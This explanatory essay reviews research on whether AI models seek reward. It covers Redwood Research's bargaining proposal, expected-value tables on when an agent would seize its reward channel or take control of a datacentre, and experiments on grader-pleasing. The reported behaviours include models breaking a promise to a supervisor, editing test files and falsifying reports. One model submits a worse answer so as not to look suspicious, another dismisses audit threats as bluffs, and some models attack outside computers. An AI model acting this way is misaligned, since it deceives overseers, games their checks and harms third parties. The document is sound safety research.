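The rule works only if the AI gets nothing extra from taking over. Redwood Research lists several preferences that would take a lot of resources or be dangerous to satisfy, including wanting to disable monitoring, wanting to influence the model that does a company's most important work, and wanting reward only as a step towards lasting power. If an AI has a few of these but mostly has preferences that are easy to satisfy, satisfying the easy ones could make things worse, because the others would then have more influence on what it does. The essay gives the example of an AI that is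 90% easily satisfied and 10% ambitious. Once the easy preferences are satisfied, nearly all the remaining ones are ambitious, although the AI could still lose what it was given if it gets caught.

Redwood Research thinks the main obstacle to the plan is that developers may not be able to find out what an AI wants. An AI may not believe the offer, or may think it shameful to admit that it wants reward. The essay describes two informal trials in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, could choose between a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, and a 90% chance of getting any cheap thing it wanted. The model said it didn't think it had preferences of this kind, and took the donation only reluctantly, if at all. It is hard to know how seriously to take those answers.

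Guaranteeing the AI its reward might also make it lazy. A model that keeps working after its code has failed the tests ten times may be doing so for the reward, and may give up sooner if the reward is guaranteed. Developers could train it to try harder despite the guarantee, but that training might make it care less about the guaranteed reward. But an AI that no longer needed to pursue a high score might do better work on problems where nobody can check the answer. Redwood Research thinks developers should measure the effect before using the scheme widely.

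If an agent wants influence in deployment, giving it that influence has a further drawback. Once it has as much influence as it can get in the near future, any slight interest in later influence may start to guide its choices. Mallen thinks it might then try to secure its position by taking control of the datacentre or the company.

Cohen and Redwood Research reach such different conclusions largely because they imagine agents with different horizons. Alex wants a reward for each task and, once it arrives, wants nothing more from that task. Cohen's agent wants all its future rewards. Rewarding it today doesn't guarantee next year's reward, and it has to consider that the developers might change their minds, go bankrupt or die. Redwood Research also accepts that the scheme has a limit. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that at some level of ability, "taking over becomes the most reliable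 way" for an AI to get what it wants, even if what it wants is easy to provide. In the formula, p can approach 1 as the AI becomes more capable, while 0.99 × t cannot exceed 0.99.

### Working, bargaining and seizing control

Whether an agent seizes its reward channel depends on its alternatives. Suppose the calendar agent cares about one reward, worth 1 to it, and has an 80% chance of earning it through honest work. The developers also make an offer like the one to Alex, and the agent is 95% sure they will keep their word. Trying to seize the channel takes time and effort, which the agent counts as a loss of 0.05, and it gets no reward if the attempt fails.

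| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work, with no offer | 0.80 | 0.800 |
| Accepting the developers' offer | 0.95 × 0.99 | 0.941 |
| Seizure with a 50% chance of success | 0.50 − 0.05 | 0.450 |
| Seizure with a 90% chance of success | 0.90 − 0.05 | 0.850 |
| Seizure with a 99.5% chance of success | 0.995 − 0.05 | 0.945 |

The offer raises the chance of success at which the agent should attempt a seizure from 85% to just over 99%. So the offer makes a difference to an agent that is fairly capable but not overwhelmingly so.

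By contrast, suppose a paperclip agent's utility is the number of paperclips, and people would let it have a thousandth of the paperclips it could make by controlling the world. Even a 1% chance of taking over is then worth ten times as much to it as cooperating. People would have to give up nearly everything to get it to cooperate.

But an agent that wants to keep a high score for a long time can be nearly as hard to satisfy. Suppose its reward channel survives each period with probability q = 0.99 while people maintain it, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for each period the channel survives. Seizing the channel would raise q to 0.999, but a failed attempt would leave the agent with nothing. If it cares about one period, it needs about a 99% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile, because it would gain at most 0.999 and already expects 0.99. If it cares about 1,000 periods, it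 expects a total of 99 from cooperating and 632 from a successful seizure, so a 16% chance is enough. If it already gets the maximum reward each period, people can't give it more reward per period, but they could offer it more security. If they could credibly raise q to 0.998 themselves, the agent would expect 432 from cooperating and would need a 68% chance of success.

If an agent's preferences are easy for developers to satisfy, a thief, a foreign government or another AI could also easily win it over by offering to satisfy them. Redwood Research thinks such agents might respond even to promises from outside the company, which is a further reason for developers to satisfy those preferences first.

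Usually, the agent will also have easier ways to cheat than seizing anything. It can write code that passes only the tests it expects, or leave a problem out of its report. Redwood Research says current models do such things routinely, and worries most about safety research, where people can't easily tell good work from work that only looks good. An agent doesn't need a long horizon or a strong desire for reward to hand in a report that omits a problem, because doing so takes almost no effort and will probably get a good rating.

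## What tests of language models show

An agent that cares about its ratings might do whatever it thinks the rater likes, or it might try to change what the rater sees, thinks or records. Most experiments on trained language models have tested only whether models do what they think will score well.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether a model would change its reward directly. They trained a model on a series of tasks that invited increasingly serious cheating, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. Then they gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote that code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Training on lesser cheating therefore did very occasionally lead to tampering that the model hadn't been trained to do. But we can't tell from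 the count why the model usually left the code alone. It may not have cared about reward, or it may not have thought of changing the code.

### Opposite beliefs about the grader

A grader is the rater or set of tests that scores a model's output. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model's behaviour can't show whether it is trying to please the grader or the developers. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, separated these two aims by changing what models believed about the grader.

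The researchers taught models the grader's tastes by training them on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers that treated a false claim as fact. The documents described only what various parties liked and never showed an AI acting on those likes, because a model might simply have copied the behaviour. The researchers could have put the grader's tastes in the prompt instead, but capable models tend to recognise this as a test. In one example, a model followed the user's stated preference over the grader's because it thought graders would really reward that.

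The false claims were about three choices of programming style where neither option is better, such as single or double quotation marks. The method failed in early attempts, when the documents described only one party's taste. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, so it adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns that the grader likes double quotes might use them because it assumes that users like them too.

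The final version therefore describes two parties who disagree. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers double quotes and that users prefer single quotes. Another copy learns the reverse. If f is one style, ¬f the alternative, G the grader and D the other party, the measure is

gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

R is the share of a copy's programs that use style f. The copy in the first term believes that the grader prefers f and the other party prefers ¬f. If f is double quotes, and this copy uses them in 80% of its programs while the other copy uses them in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that sided with users and near zero for one that ignored both parties.

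A gap in percentage points can't grow much when a style is already very common or very rare, so the researchers convert each rate R to its log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), before subtracting and averaging over many tasks. A rise from 1% to 10% then counts as 2.4, and a rise from 50% to 59% as 0.36. When k programs out of n use the style, they calculate R as (k + 1) / (n + 2), because a rate of 0% or 100% would have infinite log-odds.

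The study compares the grader with people who use coding assistants, with OpenAI's leadership, and with an invented European law that a coding model should have little reason to care about. It used 4,600 documents about each party's taste in each style, with nearly the same amount of text for each. Every reported rate comes from a single trained copy, but when the researchers repeated one setting five times with an earlier version of the method, the final rates all fell between 82% and 86%. The five sets of documents overlapped heavily, so the true variation is probably larger.

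### From early to late checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve ability and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party the grader was paired with. The gaps between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

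This comparison shows that the later checkpoints weren't just becoming more obedient to everyone, but it doesn't rule out that they had absorbed the documents better. Better absorption wouldn't create a gap in a model that was indifferent between users and leadership, but it could widen an existing gap in the grader's favour. The researchers looked into this and several other explanations separately, and concluded that none adequately accounted for the rise.

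The rise was pronounced in two of the four main sets of tasks, but smaller and less certain in the other two. It was also observed in only one training run. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the result as a finding about o3. That could mislead readers, because the o3 that OpenAI released had apparently been through safety training that these checkpoints lacked.

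### Breaking a promise

Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one task, a model needs a restricted tool to finish its program, but can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. Before the test, one copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. The table shows the share of runs in which each copy broke its promise, and the gaps calculated from those shares.

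| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned anything from the documents, so that rate does not show that the documents taught it to lie. The big change was in the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty. It nearly always kept the promise, even though it also believed that the leadership wanted the task finished at all costs. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than before. The researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more salient in general.

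They found the same pattern in a second task, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The gap was small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

In one promise-breaking run, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regards any deception as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, made the promise and broke it by using the tool. The model deceived the supervisor to please the grader, but it did nothing to the grader. None of these experiments tested whether a model would try to change the grader's standards, replace the grader or write in its own score. A student who learns what an examiner likes and writes accordingly cares about the mark, but may have no interest in bribing the examiner. The experiments are therefore better evidence that models care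 about ratings than that they are inclined to influence raters.

### Checking the method on models with known aims

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. For example, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points on one style.

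The method did less well with the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers note that the original model already leaned that way, and that the training to please users seemed to work least well. The version did move towards users compared with the original, which suggests that the method is better at detecting a change in a model than at showing which party the model puts first.

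Redwood Research supplied two more models, which it had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Both had learned to pass the tests by editing the test files. The table shows the gap in the grader's favour on one style, averaged over the three other parties.

| Model | Before this training | After this training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

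The smaller change in Kimi K2.5 matches Redwood Research's impression that the training affected that model less. The invented documents never mentioned altering tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than one trick.

Altering the tests is tampering, so in this case tampering and attention to the grader's tastes increased together. But Redwood Research's training had rewarded the tampering. The result suggests that learning to tamper can make a model more attentive to its grader, but it doesn't show that an attentive model will start to tamper.

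### An odd or even number

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test on the same o3 training run. A user asks for an odd or an even number, but the prompt also contains a hint that the other kind will be rewarded. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a late checkpoint for a random odd number. The checkpoint notices the hint, reasons that it should give an even number, and answers 4.

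The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the models followed the hint, but the late checkpoint consistently followed it more often than the early checkpoint and the released o3 did. The model ignored the hint when the label was something to avoid, such as "cost" or "loss", and over the course of training it became more likely to follow one labelled "score" or "grade". By the end of the run, it would even decode a hint written in a programming language designed to be nearly unreadable, by reasoning alone, and then follow it.

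Warnings reduced this behaviour but didn't stop it. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned and that the developers didn't want it. It also sometimes did so when told that an audit was almost certain, or that a human would read its reasoning after any violation. In some of those cases, it reasoned its way to the conclusion that the threat of review was a bluff.

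The test measures which of two conflicting lines in a prompt the model acts on. The model gives up what the user asked for in return for a supposed reward, which is close to how Turner defined a reward optimizer, as something that chooses reward over the task. But the model can only pick a number, so it can't tamper with anything. We also don't know whether it believed any reward was at stake, and the essay warns against assuming that a model believes whatever the prompt says about consequences.

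The lower rate in the released o3 is hard to interpret. In the discussion below the essay, one participant argues that safety training did not fully remove the tendency, and that the released model often refrains because it has recognised the test. If so, the lower rate partly measures how well the model spots tests. Højmark and colleagues also worried that putting the grader's preferences in the prompt could make the model recognise it was being tested.

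### What a model learns before it cheats

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked at an earlier stage. They trained seven open models on programming problems. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed, but the testing software had three known weaknesses that a program could exploit. They used a complete set of tests, kept out of the main training runs, to check whether the programs worked.

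Beigi and colleagues looked for three abilities: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the flawed tests will accept it, and working out how to exploit the difference. They asked the model direct questions about the same solutions throughout training, and two other language models scored its answers. They also looked for signs of each ability in the model's internal activity. The table gives the training step at which each ability appeared.

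| What appeared | In answers to questions | In internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 27 | 22 |
| Predicting the flawed tests' verdict | 47 | 43 |
| Working out an exploit | 103 | 96 |

Sustained cheating began only at about step 164. From then on, at least a quarter of the programs passed the flawed tests but failed almost all of the complete ones.

The abilities also helped predict how much a model would cheat later. Checkpoints that cheated in under 5% of their programs but often showed all three abilities were cheating in 37% twenty steps later. Checkpoints that already cheated in 15–30% of their programs but rarely showed all three abilities were at 25% after the same interval. So developers who tracked only cheating could have misjudged which checkpoints would cheat more later.

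Another of the experiments separates knowing how to fool a test from wanting to. At about step 180, when 40% of the model's programs cheated, the researchers began to base the reward on the complete tests. The share fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model did almost as well as before on the questions about fooling the flawed tests. After 80 steps, the researchers brought the flawed tests back. Sustained cheating returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

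We would expect this if training had changed what the model did without removing what it knew. It doesn't show whether the model wanted reward. When the researchers repaired two of the three weaknesses, the model switched to exploiting the third. Training alone can explain this switch, as it can explain why the chat model began to talk users out of booking.

Beigi and colleagues also removed the patterns of internal activity they had linked to the three abilities. Cheating fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on a separate measure of coding fell only from 61% to 59%. But the model also wrote fewer programs that passed the flawed tests by honestly solving part of the problem, and ordinary failures increased. The patterns therefore seem to help the model pass a particular set of tests, whether honestly or by cheating.

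### Signs in newer models

Anthropic has looked for awareness of graders inside its recent models. Højmark and colleagues report that it found signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. For two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of grading in coding environments where models could easily exploit the grader, and in 6% the model was actively trying to exploit it.

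The 24% and 5% figures don't show a trend, because only the 24% is limited to the riskiest environments. A model can also expect a grader without wanting its approval. There is some evidence that this awareness affects behaviour, since Fable 5 behaved differently and earned less reward when Anthropic suppressed its internal representation of the grader. According to Digital Applied, the awareness mostly changes how the model presents its work, such as by hedging or pointing out that the work was done "as you asked", and not the code itself.

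Remarks of that kind are a mild way of influencing a rater. Højmark and colleagues cite a more striking case from the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is only one case, but the model was trying to control what a checker would believe, which goes well beyond following a grader's tastes.

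Other models have gone far outside their tasks to get a good result. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had used its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests. Rogero also describes a July incident in which OpenAI models attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests the models had been given.

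The July incident is the clearest evidence here that pursuing a good result can lead a model to interfere with other people's property. It isn't clear that the models were pursuing reward. They seem to have been seeking answers, and an agent whose only goal was to complete its assigned test could have done the same. The evidence is mixed on whether such behaviour becomes more common as models improve. Rogero reports that more capable models cheated more in two comparisons, except for one company's models in each, and cheated less in a third.

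### Offering a model its own reward

A more direct way to test whether a model wants a high score is to let it set the score. Redwood Research describes experiments called honest tests, in which developers offer a model full control of its parameters and training inside an isolated system. They tell it truthfully what is going on and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum or does something else undesirable. Denison's model had a similar opportunity, but nobody had told it that it was free to change its reward.

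An agent that cares only about reward on the current episode should accept an offer to write its own score, even if it expects the developers to refuse to deploy it afterwards. An agent that wants influence in deployment has a reason to decline, and one that cares only about doing its task has no use for the offer. An honest test can therefore show whether a model is satisfied with a score it wrote itself, which a test of whether it follows the grader's tastes can't show.

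A model that cares only about reward may still turn the offer down if it doubts that the offer is real. The developers might interrupt as soon as it touches the reward, then train it not to do that again. Suppose the model expects a reward of 0.8 for ordinary work, while setting its own reward would bring 1 if the offer is real and 0 if it is a trap. It should then accept only if it thinks the offer is more than 80% likely to be real, so it would refuse if it were only 70% sure.

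Developers could try to earn a reputation for honesty or train the model to be more trusting, but Redwood Research warns that both approaches may fail. Experiments that teach models false beliefs presumably make that reputation harder to earn.

Training against a bad result could also spoil the test. A model that loses reward whenever it accepts such an offer may just learn not to believe the offer. Training could also favour an agent that is willing to give up reward now to have influence later, and such an agent would pass. If a model maximises its own reward in an honest test, that is therefore important evidence, but a refusal is much harder to interpret.

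### Does cheating show a wish for reward?

In December 2025 Turner argued that language models' frequent cheating doesn't show that they want reward. He thinks the term "reward hacking" is confusing because it covers two different things. In *reward optimization*, an AI tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting its reward function. In *specification gaming*, it finds an unintended way to do well on the task as written, such as listing the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Turner thinks nearly all observed cases are specification gaming. As evidence, he cites Denison's experiment, in which the model hardly ever rewrote a reward function that was obviously broken.

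He also doubts that reading a model's reasoning can settle the matter. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what people have written about AI.

Turner has described the published result that would prove him wrong. It would have to show a model choosing a higher reward signal over completing the task, when it cannot have both, more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The model would also have to try to influence the signal itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have to have produced this behaviour, without instructions or examples that told the model to maximise reward.

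The experiments on o3 don't meet this standard. The late checkpoint that broke its promise in 87% of runs was completing the task and didn't interfere with the reward signal. In the odd-or-even test, the model gave up the task for a supposed reward, but it had no way to influence the signal. Turner now thinks such a result is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models are trained on so many stories about clever AIs that pursue reward and may come to see themselves that way. He still predicts that training won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously.

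A critic replied to Turner that models such as o3 do aim for reward in a weak sense. They seem to want to "solve the task", but what they count as solving it, which may include tampering with the tests, is often closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. The critic agreed that o3 probably wouldn't seize its own reward circuit if it could, but argued that if models came to want to solve tasks whatever the consequences, training would become unsafe for much the same reasons as if they wanted reward.

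Another critic raised the case of an AI that was supposed to speed up a function but instead changed the timer to report zero. This looked more like an attack on the measurement than an unintended solution. Someone replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, so the AI had not changed the reward function itself. Everitt and colleagues call this RF-input tampering. But Turner's own standard counts deceiving the process that assigns reward as influencing the signal, so a false timer reading could fall into both of his categories.

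Turner argues persuasively against the claim that current models mainly want a register to hold a high number. The argument gives less support to the claim that they have no reason to interfere with the reward channel, because an agent that only wants its tests to pass may still weaken those tests.

### For its own sake or as a means

Even if a model cares about its grader's approval, the contrastive study can't show whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, because in both cases its behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader.

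The discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* is largely about the difficulty of telling what a model wants. One participant, who had studied the late o3 checkpoint, recalled that many people found its behaviour less worrying because they thought it wanted only reward on the current episode. The participant thought nobody could tell whether that was true. Almost any question about reward led the model to reason at length about the question's real purpose, including what the developers wanted it to think they wanted, so observers could read nearly any motive into its reasoning.

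A critic answered that the odd-or-even test works a little like an honest test. A model with long-term plans should avoid such obvious misbehaviour, because it alerts developers to a problem they can train away fairly easily. The critic therefore took the checkpoint's following the hint as some evidence that it had no such plans.

The participant disagreed for several reasons. The checkpoint had been through no safety training, so it hadn't learned that looking misaligned could have bad consequences for it. It often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it, or that the developers secretly wanted it to follow the hint. Developers rarely respond to this sort of misbehaviour with enough retraining to remove a hidden goal, so a model with long-term plans might correctly decide that misbehaving carried little risk. And a model that had started seeking reward to serve a distant goal might keep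 doing so out of habit, without thinking about the goal each time.

Even so, the participant doubted that this checkpoint was secretly working towards anything, because it wasn't capable enough for long tasks. The critic accepted that the two motives may be hard to tell apart, but still thought that following the hint would be a very bad idea for a model with a coherent long-term plan. Both positions seem reasonable. The test is some evidence that the model isn't a careful schemer, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't have a distant goal it pursues clumsily.

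Some of the researchers behind the contrastive study have suggested extending their method to this question. They would change what a model believes the grader can do, rather than what it believes the grader likes. One copy of the model would learn that graders can block its long-term goal, and the other that they can't. A model that wanted approval for its own sake would try to please the grader in both cases, while one that wanted approval only as a means to its long-term goal wouldn't try to please a grader it believed was powerless. To write the documents, however, the researchers would first have to guess the model's long-term goal.
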